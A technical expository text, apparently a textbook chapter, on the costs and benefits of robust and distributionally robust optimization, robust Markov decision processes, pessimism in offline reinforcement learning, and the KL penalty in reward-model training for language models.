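Studies use "the price of robustness" for quantities that can differ widely. One is the loss in nominal value, as defined above. Another is the average loss in true value, which depends on how the nominal and robust solutions perform when the data vary. A planner also needs to know how much the protection improves the worst case.

The drug company from the section on uncertainty sets illustrates all three. The robust plan's projected profit is $525, or 6%, lower than the nominal plan's, which is the nominal value lost. If the nominal plan's raw material contains the lowest possible amount of the active agent, that plan earns about $1,400 less than the robust one, which is the worst-case improvement. If the content is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range, and the company has no use for any surplus of the agent, the nominal plan earns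 about $7,860 on average, $435 less than the robust plan.

The loss in nominal value overstates the sacrifice here because it compares the robust plan with a profit that the nominal plan earns only half the time. The comparison is even less fair for PILOT4, where the price of less than 1% is measured against the cost of a nominal solution that often violates the constraints when the data contain small errors. A fairer comparison includes the cost of repairing the nominal solution when it fails. With that cost included, the robust schedules in the Japanese solar example were over 1.1% cheaper than the nominal one.

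The average cost of robustness depends on the price the planner puts on a failure. Forghani and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of line failures and valued each kilowatt-hour of unserved demand at one euro. At that price, the robust plans cost 0.1 to 0.2% more on average than the unprotected plan. In the severe case, the robust plan would be cheaper on average if unserved demand were valued at more than about €3 per kilowatt-hour, but in the mildest case the threshold is about €70. The worst-case improvement doesn't depend on this price. In the severe case, the robust plan cut the largest shortage in any simulated year from 1,371 gigawatt-hours to 2.

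Protection can also work like insurance, with a small loss on average and a larger gain in bad years. *InFlow* (2026), a study of seasonal energy storage, found that a robust policy raised the average yearly cost by 0.0034 in the model's units and lowered the average cost over the worst tenth of years by 0.0359, about ten times as much. When the dry season was worse than the model assumed, the extra average cost disappeared and the benefit in bad years remained.

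To judge whether robustness is worth its price, the benefit and the price must be measured at the same level of protection. *A Robust Optimization Framework for Flexible Industrial Energy Scheduling* (2025), which schedules electricity use at a cement plant, reports that robust scheduling lowered the worst-case cost by 2% at one level of risk aversion and raised the expected cost by 55% at another. Because the two figures come from different levels, they don't show whether either schedule was worth its price.

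In the most expensive of these recent cases, protection didn't reduce high costs. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) plans electricity supply for a Californian agency that buys power for local communities, treating only market prices as uncertain. The study reports a price of robustness of about 15%, but this compares the protected plan's cost at adverse prices with the unprotected plan's cost at expected prices. The plans' own costs are easier to compare.

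| Cost in billions of dollars | Unprotected plan | Highly protected plan |
|---|---|---|
| At expected prices | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Average over simulated prices | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Average over the worst 5% of simulations | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The protected plan costs more on every line. Its only advantage is predictability, since it costs no more than planned in bad cases. It guards against low export prices by including less solar capacity, which also means giving up export income when prices are normal. The simulated prices stayed close to the agency's own projections, so they barely tested the plan against the extreme prices it guards against. The unprotected plan also had no constraint violations to prevent, because the uncertain prices affect only the objective.

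## When protected decisions do better in practice

The Californian agency's protected plan cost more than the unprotected one, but its cost was easier to predict. Whether that makes it a success depends on the planner's goal, which may be a lower average cost or a smaller loss if the assumed distribution is wrong. Some planners only want a reported cost they can trust, which doesn't require a better decision.

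### A limit on average performance

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that a broad class of protected methods cannot improve on the regret of sample average approximation (SAA), to first order, as data accumulate. The class includes regularization, divergence balls, many Wasserstein balls and penalties added to Bayesian models.

The theorem requires the true cost to be smooth and curved around its optimum, and the number of decision variables to stay fixed as the record grows. The observations must also be independent and come from the distribution that will apply when the decision is used. The decision must respond smoothly to the data and to the amount of protection $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ must shrink to zero as the record grows. Moment sets like Scarf's fall outside the theorem because they don't shrink to a single distribution,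 so their decisions generally don't converge to the best one.

Near the optimum $x^*$, the protected decision is approximately $x^*+e+\lambda k$. Here $e$ is the sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and $k$ is the direction in which protection moves the decision. If $H$ is the curvature of the true cost at the optimum, the regret is approximately

$$\tfrac12 e^THe+\lambda\,k^THe+\tfrac12\lambda^2k^THk.$$

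The first term is SAA's regret. The middle term averages to zero, because in a large sample the error is equally likely to point in either direction, so it only makes the regret more variable. The last term is the regret added by the bias that protection introduces, and it is never negative.

If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the two extra terms become negligible and protection makes no first-order difference. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and the regret is worse. If it shrinks at exactly the rate $1/\sqrt n$, the regret is larger on average and more variable. So even a planner who minds large regrets more than small ones has no first-order reason to prefer the protected decision.

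The newspaper vendor from the section on average values shows the size of the effect. With demand uniform between 50 and 150, an order of $x$ papers earns on average

$$1312.5-0.1\,(x-125)^2.$$

With 100 days of data, SAA's order has a standard error of about 4.3 papers, which gives an average regret of about 1.9. Shifting every order by another 4.3 papers, up or down, roughly doubles the average regret to 3.8.

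Regularization can still help when there are few observations, because the theorem doesn't cover gains that shrink faster than $1/n$. Suppose the cost is $(x-\xi)^2$, so the best decision is the mean of $\xi$, and the mean and standard deviation are both 1. With ten observations, SAA's average regret is 0.1, and multiplying the sample mean by 10/11 lowers it to 0.091, a gain of 9%. With 100 observations, the best multiplier is 100/101 and the gain is only 1%. The planner would need to know the true mean and standard deviation to find these multipliers.

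The earlier guarantees for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) still hold, because they concern whether the reported cost is a reliable upper bound on the true cost. Lam accepts that such a bound is useful when the stakes are high.

### What slight robustness buys

The case for DRO looks better if the goal is reliability. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version that subtracts a penalty for straying from the observed distribution, with a parameter $\delta$ for the amount of robustness. For small $\delta$, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to $\delta$, while the bias lowers the average reward only in proportion to $\delta^2$. (There is also an effect on the average of order $\delta/n$, which can go either way.)

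Variance matters here because the worst average reward in a small $\chi^2$ ball of radius $r$ is $\sqrt r$ standard deviations below the nominal average, as the section on DRO showed. The table applies this to the vendor, with $r = 0.04$.

| Order | Mean profit if demand is as assumed | Variance of profit, compared with an order of 125 | Mean profit under the worst distribution in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
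| 130 | 1,310.0 | +11% | 1,205.5 |
| 125 | 1,312.5 | – | 1,213.3 |
| 120 | 1,310.0 | −12% | 1,216.8 |
| 115 | 1,302.5 | −24% | 1,215.9 |
| 105 | 1,272.5 | −47% | 1,200.3 |

Ordering five newspapers fewer than the optimum lowers average profit by 2.5 and cuts the variance by 12%. Ordering ten fewer cuts the variance about twice as much but lowers average profit four times as much. Too much protection gives a worse result even under the worst distribution. This happens at an order of 105, where the lost profit outweighs the benefit of lower sensitivity.

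Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern in a portfolio of ten US industries, estimated from only 50 months of returns. They estimated by bootstrap that moderate robustness lowered the variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. Every level of robustness lowered expected utility, so an investor who tuned the model for expected utility alone would have chosen no robustness. Ambiguity sets sized for 90 to 99% confidence gave very conservative portfolios. In a second example, a model for classifying breast tumors, slight robustness improved the average score by 1.1% and cut its variance by a third.

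Lam objects to counting the variance at all, because a planner who dislikes risk should already include that in the objective, and because the fluctuations average out if the decision is used many times. This is convincing as long as the distribution is right. If it is wrong, every repetition has the same error, and the loss doesn't average out. It is then worth giving something up to reduce the variance, although resampling old data, as in the bootstrap, cannot show how much the reduction is worth under a new distribution.

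### Optimistic models

If protection adds a bias, the opposite bias might sometimes do better. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, optimize for the best distribution near the data instead of the worst, which they call *distributionally optimistic optimization*. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, either a slightly pessimistic or a slightly optimistic model has a higher average reward than SAA when the record is finite.

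In their example, a vendor buys an item for 9, sells it for 10 and has 30 past demands to learn from. SAA tends to order too little, and an optimistic model raises the order by giving more weight to high demand. Over 5,000 simulated records, SAA earned 189 on average, every pessimistic model earned less, and the best optimistic one earned 193. The 193 figure can't be exact, because no order can earn more than about 190.9 on average under the demand distribution they specify. If SAA's 189 is right, the optimistic model's true advantage is at most 2.

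The advantage is also small in theory. The best amount of optimism or pessimism is of order $1/n$ and the gain is of order $1/n^2$, which is negligible beside a regret of order $1/n$, so the result is consistent with Lam's theorem. The optimistic decision is always more sensitive to errors in the distribution than SAA's, so optimism slightly improves average performance but makes the decision less reliable.

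The planner must also find out which direction helps. In the inventory example, the bootstrap picked the right direction 88% of the time with 30 observations but only 49% of the time with 15, which is no better than chance. The potential gain is largest when there are few observations, but that is also when the planner has the least information about how to achieve it.

### Outside the theorem's premises

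Protection is most likely to lower average cost where Lam's premises fail. With few data, second-order gains can matter, as in the example with ten observations. Lam also cites inventory methods that, for an assumed family of demand distributions, beat SAA at every sample size and parameter value. A company with many similar small problems can also gain by pulling each solution toward a pooled one.

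If the cost isn't smooth, SAA's regret may shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$, and in some examples a $\chi^2$ ball improves the rate to $1/n$. When there are many variables but only a few matter, a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients works well. Some Wasserstein balls are equivalent to such penalties, so they share this advantage.

Rare losses can make a fairly long record misleading. Suppose that a loss of 1,000 occurs on one day in 500 and that a precaution costing 1 a day prevents it. The precaution is worth taking, because the expected loss without it is 2 a day. But 82% of 100-day records contain no such loss, and a planner who applies SAA to one of those records will not take the precaution. The average cost of using SAA is therefore 1.82 a day, compared with 1 for always taking the precaution. DRO helps only if its ambiguity set includes losses that are missing from the record,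 so the planner has to know from another source that they are possible.

When the distribution itself changes, more old data don't help, and protection lowers the true cost only if it guards against that kind of change. If the newspaper vendor's whole demand distribution shifts down by 10 papers, the best order falls from 125 to 115. The old order then has a regret of 10, while a cautious order of 120 has a regret of only 2.5. If the distribution shifts up by 10 instead, the old order again has a regret of 10, but the cautious order has a regret of 22.5.

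### Noisy and corrupted records

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) distinguishes three problems with data: there may be too few observations, every measurement may be slightly off, and a small fraction of the entries may be entirely false. Only the first goes away as more data are collected. A Kullback–Leibler ball handles the shortage of observations efficiently but can severely understate the true cost when measurements are noisy. A Wasserstein ball allows for noise but may have to be very large to cover sampling error as well.

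They first build a set for the other two problems. It lets every observation move within a stated noise range, and lets a fraction $\alpha$ of them move anywhere. The worst case is simple to calculate. It raises each loss to its highest value within the noise range, then replaces the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest losses by the largest loss possible. Suppose that every recorded loss is 10, there is no noise, up to 1% of the entries may be false, and the largest possible loss is 1,000. The reported average is then

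$$0.99\times10+0.01\times1000=19.9,$$

almost twice the recorded one, however long the record is.

Traditional robust statistics, by contrast, reduces the influence of extreme observations. Bennouna and Van Parys argue that discarding outliers is sound only if the planner can assume something about the true distribution, such as a limit on its variance. Without such an assumption, an extreme loss in the data may be real, and a false entry may have replaced another extreme loss.

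Their *holistic* method adds a Kullback–Leibler ball to cover sampling error. Like the swapped Kullback–Leibler ball in the section on DRO, it gives the lowest cost estimates of any method with an equally strong guarantee, but its guarantee also covers noisy and false data. The optimization problem is about as hard to solve as one that protects against noise alone. The guarantee concerns whether the cost estimates can be trusted, so experiments are needed to show whether the decisions perform better.

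### Mixing SAA with DRO

A planner who thinks SAA too optimistic and DRO too cautious can minimize a weighted average of the two costs. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* studies this mixture, with weight $1-\theta$ on the sample average and $\theta$ on the worst case. If $\theta$ shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the decision converges to the optimal decision under mild conditions, even with a moment set that would not converge on its own.

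Under mild conditions, some weight $\theta$ on DRO also makes the reported value an unbiased estimate of the best attainable value. With 20 days of data, SAA overstates the newspaper vendor's best attainable profit by 8.9 on average. DRO with a Wasserstein ball of radius one paper lowers the reported profit by 20 at every order quantity near the best one, so a weight of about 45% on DRO removes the bias.

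However, this mixture makes the reported profit more accurate without changing the order, so the vendor still earns 10.6 less than the best order would. The reported profit now matches what the best order would earn, but it is still higher than what the vendor will earn. Removing the whole disappointment of 19.5 would take a weight of about 98%.

### Portfolios against equal weights

The longest-running practical test is in finance, where investors estimate many quantities from short records. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Richard Michaud called portfolio optimizers "estimation-error maximizers" because they favor assets whose estimates are too optimistic.

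DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared optimized portfolios with portfolios that divide the money equally. They tested 14 models on seven data sets. Some models were designed to limit estimation error, for example by shrinking the estimates or forbidding short sales. In the main tests, they estimated each model from the previous 120 months of data, recorded the portfolio's return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated these steps.

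No model was consistently better than equal weights on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), on a measure of the investor's utility, or on the amount of trading required. With sector portfolios from the S&P 500, the classic optimized portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted and tested on the same data. On new data its ratio was 0.08, so the first figure had overstated its performance, and it also did worse than equal weights, which achieved 0.19.

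The main difficulty is estimating average returns. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, its average over 120 months has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, which can be as large as the average. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the classic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. They also pointed out that their assets were mostly diversified portfolios already. This favors equal weights, because dividing money equally among individual stocks would leave more avoidable risk.

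Later replies mostly dispute the 2009 study's inputs and choice of models. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed its short rolling samples. Their optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights when based on longer records, or even on simple but plausible assumptions about returns. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argued that the study had focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They found that optimization often beat equal weights before trading costs, and they designed low-turnover strategies that did so even when those costs were high.

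These replies weaken the claim that optimization is useless, but they support the diagnosis, since their methods work by relying less on noisy estimates of returns. Equal weighting is an extreme form of protection, because it is the optimal portfolio for a very large Wasserstein ball. Its success is evidence that heavy protection can improve average performance when data are scarce, though not that any particular ambiguity set will. Bennouna and Van Parys report that their holistic method gave a better trade-off between risk and return on real stock data than four other optimized portfolios, but the comparison did not include equal weights.

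An investor can also combine equal weights with an optimized portfolio. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, used the data to decide how much of each to hold. Their combinations did better than the optimized portfolios alone, and beat equal weights in most of their tests.

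## Robustness and pessimism in reinforcement learning

The investors in the previous section chose a portfolio once, from a short record. A delivery robot, or a doctor treating a long illness, makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects later choices. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good rules for making such sequences of decisions. It relies on estimates, so it is open to the same errors as the methods described so far. But in a sequence, the tendency to choose options that errors make look better than they are recurs at every step, and the safety margin can recur too.

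### States, actions and values

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system is in some *state* $s$ and the decision maker takes an *action* $a$. The action earns a *reward* $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition probability* $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Both depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

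The best attainable value from each state satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

The expression in braces is the *action value* of $a$ in state $s$. To solve the equation, a computer can start with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replace it with the result of evaluating the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most $\gamma$.

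In practice, the rewards and transition probabilities are estimates, so choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose that every state offers three actions, all truly worth zero, and that the estimated rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. At the last step, the best-looking action appears to be worth 0.85 on average, as in Smith and Winkler's example. One step earlier, every estimate includes that 0.85, and taking the maximum adds another 0.85. Over ten steps without discounting, the decision maker overestimates the total reward by 8.5 on average.

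This assumes that all three actions lead to the same next state. If they lead to different states, the maximum also favors states whose own values are overestimated, and the overestimate after two steps is about 1.90 instead of 1.69.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show how such errors turn into regret. Let $e_h(s,a)$ be the overestimate that arises at step $h$: the estimated action value minus the value that exact rewards and transition probabilities would give, with the same estimates for all later steps. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that looks best and $\pi^*$ is the policy that is best, then over $H$ steps

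$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\,e_h(s_h,a_h)\;-\;\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\,e_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The second sum is easier to control because the best policy doesn't depend on the data. The first can be large even if every estimate is right on average, because $\hat\pi$ selects the actions whose values are most overestimated.

### Worst-case transitions

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the estimated transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value under the worst probabilities in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973, but the standard version comes from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar (2005) and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. If $U_{s,a}$ is the set for action $a$ in state $s$, the worst-case Bellman equation is

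$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

Taking the minimum over the set of transition probabilities shifts probability toward next states with low values, as the worst distribution in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) shifts it toward expensive outcomes. Repeatedly inserting value estimates into the equation still converges at the same rate. As with DRO, if the set contains the true transition probabilities, the chosen policy's true value is at least its reported value.

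The equation relies on a condition that Iyengar calls *rectangularity*: the transition probabilities for each state and action must be free to take their worst values, whatever values the others take. The worst-case value of a state is then well defined. If one unknown quantity affects several states, its worst value for one state may be its best for another, and the worst case then depends on where the process starts.

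Without any such condition, even calculating the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a system with no decisions and a reward of 1 for every visit to a home state. The uncertain transitions must follow the links of a given network, and the probabilities of entering each state must add up to one. The worst case delays each return home for as long as possible, and the longest possible delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once. Calculating the worst-case value would therefore determine whether the network has such a tour, which is a classic NP-hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case value is NP-hard in general.

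Some links between errors are manageable. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes a weaker condition, which requires errors to be independent across states but not across the actions within a state. Suppose that exactly one of two doors leads to a prize of 1, but it is unknown which. If the uncertainty set treats the doors separately, it includes the case where neither leads to the prize, so no choice guarantees anything. If the set keeps the link, choosing by coin toss guarantees an average prize of 0.5.

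The equation also holds for some shared causes. Suppose every set of transition probabilities is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions, each with its own uncertainty set. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, the same choice of distributions is worst for every state, so treating the states separately gives the same worst case as treating them together.

### How caution compounds

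Treating linked errors as independent makes the problem solvable but can make the result far too cautious. Suppose a ferry sails out with the current and back against it, and earns 1 for each leg it completes on time. A stronger current helps on the way out and hurts equally on the way back, so the probability of being on time is $p$ on the way out and $1-p$ on the way back. The captain knows only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

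A round trip earns $p+(1-p)=1$ on average, whatever $p$ is. But the worst-case Bellman equation uses $p=0.3$ on the way out and $p=0.7$ on the way back, which gives $0.3+0.3=0.6$. A captain relying on this value would stay in port if that earned 0.8, to guard against a current that cannot occur because $p$ is the same in both directions. Over ten round trips, the calculated value is too low by 4.

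When errors really are independent, the worst-case equation is too pessimistic, because the errors rarely all do harm at once. Suppose a robot has to pass 50 junctions, with an estimated 1% chance of getting stuck at each. Its estimated probability of completing the route is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If the chance of getting stuck could be as high as 2% at any junction, the worst-case equation uses 2% at all of them, and the guaranteed probability drops to about 36%.

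Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, adapted the budget idea of Bertsimas and Sim to this setting. Their uncertainty set limits how many states can have parameters that differ from the nominal ones. If each junction independently has a 2% chance of being worse than expected, then by their formula the probability that at most five are worse is at least 99%. Guarding against any five raises the guarantee from 36% to about 58%, close to the nominal 61%.

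The budget links the states again, which makes the problem hard. Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard if the deviating states are fixed in advance, unless only the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves a stronger hardness result for policies that don't randomize.

The problem is easier to solve when a budget limits the number of steps at which the parameters can deviate. The solver adds the remaining budget to the state and works backward from the last step. But the decision maker must be able to recognize each deviation after it happens. This requirement is reasonable for a helicopter pilot who can see a storm, but less so for a robot that gets stuck once and can't tell whether the junction was bad or it was unlucky. Grand-Clément calls the requirement a significant departure from the usual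 model, in which the decision maker observes only states and actions.

A policy that makes a sequence of decisions, unlike one that makes a single decision, can also learn along the way. If the prize is behind the same door on every visit, a policy that remembers its first attempt wins every time after that. In Grand-Clément's version of this example, with a visit every other step and $\gamma=0.9$, remembering raises the guaranteed value from about 2.4 to 4.3. This advantage disappears if the set also includes every mixture of the two cases, because one mixture makes both doors equally likely to lead to the prize on each visit, and the first attempt then gives no useful information about later ones.

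### Learning from a fixed record

A decision maker who can experiment can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. Many online methods are therefore deliberately optimistic, adding a bonus to the estimated values of rarely tried actions so that the decision maker learns more about them. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed record, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, so it can't test an overestimated action before the policy is in use.

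Jin and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus. Their *lower-confidence-bound* rule estimates each action value $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, working backward from the last step, and picks the action with the highest

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a),$$

where $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is a bound on the estimation error at that step. The reduced values then enter the estimates for earlier steps. This is pessimism in the technical sense. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an explicit penalty for problems with finitely many states and actions:

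$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{C\,H\ln(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ is the permitted probability that a bound fails, $C$ is a constant, and $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times that the record contains the action. (An action that the record doesn't contain gets the same penalty as one that it contains once.)

The regret bound follows from the earlier inequality. If the bounds hold, the penalty removes every overestimate, so $e_h$ lies between $-2\Gamma_h$ and zero. The first sum, which caused the trouble, is then at most zero, and the second leaves

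$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\,\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that the best policy encounters, so the bound depends only on how well the record covers those. Poor coverage of bad actions doesn't weaken it. If the record covers the best policy's path well, the regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded sequences. The learned policy can do better than the people who produced the record if they sometimes took the right actions.

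A record that lacks the best policy can still be useful. For a single step, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most the smallest $\Delta_i+2\Gamma_i$ over all actions $i$, where $\Delta_i$ is how far action $i$ falls short of the best. The rule therefore does well if the record covers at least one good action well. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage in general. In the class of problems they study, the bound is the best possible up to factors that depend on the number of steps and the size of the model.

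Pessimism resembles a robust Markov decision process with uncertain rewards, because subtracting $\Gamma$ is the same as assuming the lowest reward in an interval. Its caution therefore also compounds over time. Suppose a policy takes ten steps and the data contain 25 observations of the reward at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimated reward has a standard error of 0.2, so subtracting two standard errors per step lowers the policy's estimated value by 4. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard error of only 0.63, so subtracting two standard errors for the whole sequence would lower the value by about 1.3. The excess caution can change the decision. With accurate estimates, the rule would choose a one-step alternative with 25 observations even if it were worth 3.5 less.

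Researchers were using pessimistic methods before much of this theory existed. In 2020, Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced *conservative Q-learning*, which trained a neural network to estimate action values while lowering its estimates for actions that were not in the data. Jin and colleagues list it among several pessimistic methods that had worked in experiments, and set out to explain why pessimism helps.

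### A rarely tried action

Suppose a record contains 100 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.5, and four trials of action B, with an average of 0.9. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard errors are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. A neutral rule picks the action with the highest average, which is B. A pessimistic rule that first subtracts two standard errors from each average gets 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so it picks A.

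If A is worth 0.5, pessimism avoids a loss of 0.3 when B is worth 0.2 and gives up a gain of 0.3 when B is worth 0.8. The record could have come from either case. The table shows each rule's average regret over all the records that each case could produce, and it includes an optimistic rule that adds two standard errors.

| Rule | B is worth 0.2 | B is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.005 | 0.251 |
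| Neutral | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Optimistic | 0.251 | 0.005 |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules are symmetric, and neither has an advantage unless the decision maker knows something about B that isn't in the record.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove a general version of this for single-step problems. They consider rules that add $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ to the average reward of each action $i$, where $n_i is the number of times the action was tried and $\alpha$ can be negative (pessimistic), zero or positive (optimistic). The lowest possible worst-case regret is roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $n_i$. Rules with a wide range of $\alpha$ come within a logarithmic factor of this, so worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

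However, the result ignores constant factors, which can be large. With the trial numbers above, the highest average regret across all differences between A and B is about 0.09 for the neutral rule and 0.40 for the other two. By this strict standard, the neutral rule is the best of the three.

Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule is close to the best on every problem. In their simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the record contained many trials of a good action and few of the others, while optimism did best when it contained many trials of the bad actions and few of the good ones.

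### The case for pessimism

Pessimism needs a good record of just one good action, whereas optimism needs good records of all the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues use this difference to argue for pessimism. In one of their arguments, a random half of the actions has a very long record and the other half has one trial each. With ten actions, pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases, but with two actions the guaranteed minimum is only 50%. These figures compare bounds, not actual regrets, though their simulations show the same pattern.

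The penalty must also be larger when there are more actions. Suppose that A is worth 0.5 and has 100 trials, as before, but there are now 100 alternatives like B, each worth 0.2 and tried four times. The neutral rule almost always picks one of the alternatives, because the luckiest of them averages about 1.45 over its four trials. Subtracting two standard errors still leads to a wrong choice nearly three quarters of the time. With a penalty of 3.9 standard errors, which a standard formula gives for 101 actions and a 5% chance of error, the rule chooses wrongly about 1% of the time. Long sequences make this problem worse, because the number of possible policies multiplies with every step.

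Their second argument measures performance by dividing the regret by the difficulty of predicting the best action's value, for someone who already knows which action is best. By this measure, pessimism is close to optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly in comparison. In the two-action example, the average error in predicting the best action's value is about 0.08 if that action is A and 0.40 if it is B. The highest ratio of regret to difficulty is 0.6 for the pessimistic rule, 1.0 for the neutral one and 3.1 for the optimistic one.

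This measure favors pessimism by design, because it allows a large regret when the data on the best action are poor, which is when pessimism does worst. A decision maker who cares only about the reward lost, not about whether the loss was hard to avoid, has little reason to use it.

The argument about coverage is stronger because it is about how records arise. Doctors and drivers mostly choose sensible actions, so their records usually cover at least one good option. A record of random trials, or of a bad policy, offers no such assurance. (Lam's theorem, that protection can't reduce average regret to first order, doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the data eventually reveal the cost of every decision.)

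### What robust training costs and gains

Recent experiments show a trade-off like the one in operations research. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trained policies with uncertainty sets of different sizes and then tested them without further training. Under nominal conditions, the average return was 0.366 without protection and between about 0.33 and 0.35 with it, a loss of roughly 4 to 10%. When the transition probabilities changed substantially, the protected policies did consistently better than the unprotected one.

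The benefit leveled off for sets larger than 0.2, where the return after the change stayed between 0.254 and 0.262. A moderate set therefore gave most of the protection, as a moderate budget does for a linear program. The protected policies still lost about a quarter of their return when conditions changed.

Whether protection is worthwhile again depends on how much conditions change. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) tested policies on a three-step problem with five states. The return of the unprotected policy dropped sharply as the perturbation grew, and all the protected policies beat it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. A planner who expects only small changes has less reason to choose a protected policy.

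In reinforcement learning, a large uncertainty set can also disrupt training. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, report that small sets give good nominal performance but little robustness, while large ones can lead to unstable training and overly conservative policies. They adjust the size of the set during training according to the policy's progress. Across several environments with varying perturbations, this gave an average return 24.1% higher than fixed sizes or simpler schedules. Some of the performance that seems to be lost to robustness may therefore be lost to poor training. Linear programs don't have this problem, since a solver can find the exact optimum for whatever set the planner chooses.

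Choosing a set of disturbances also guarantees less than it does in a robust linear program, where the solution satisfies the constraints for every parameter value in the set. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance, including sensor errors, delays and changes in a robot's dynamics. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. Many of these methods train neural networks against a learned adversary or in randomly varied simulations, which does not guarantee protection, so a planner has to test the resulting policy even against the disturbances it was trained to handle.

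## Pessimism about learned reward models

A delivery robot's reward can be measured directly, for example as the time a parcel takes to arrive, but no instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore train a *reward model* on human judgments to score answers, and then train the chatbot to score well. The scores contain errors, and the chatbot can produce so many different answers that some will score far above their true value.

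### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three stages, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. The usual statistical model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that

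$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

The reward model is a neural network that learns the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. An answer that scores one point more than another is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more is chosen 88% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model is the policy. It starts as the *reference model* $\pi_0$ from the first stage, and training changes it to a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

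$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,r(y)-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, because the reward model is least reliable for answers unlike those that people compared. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their scores differ by 2, the better-scoring one gets 88% of their combined probability with $\beta=1$, but only 55% with $\beta=10$.

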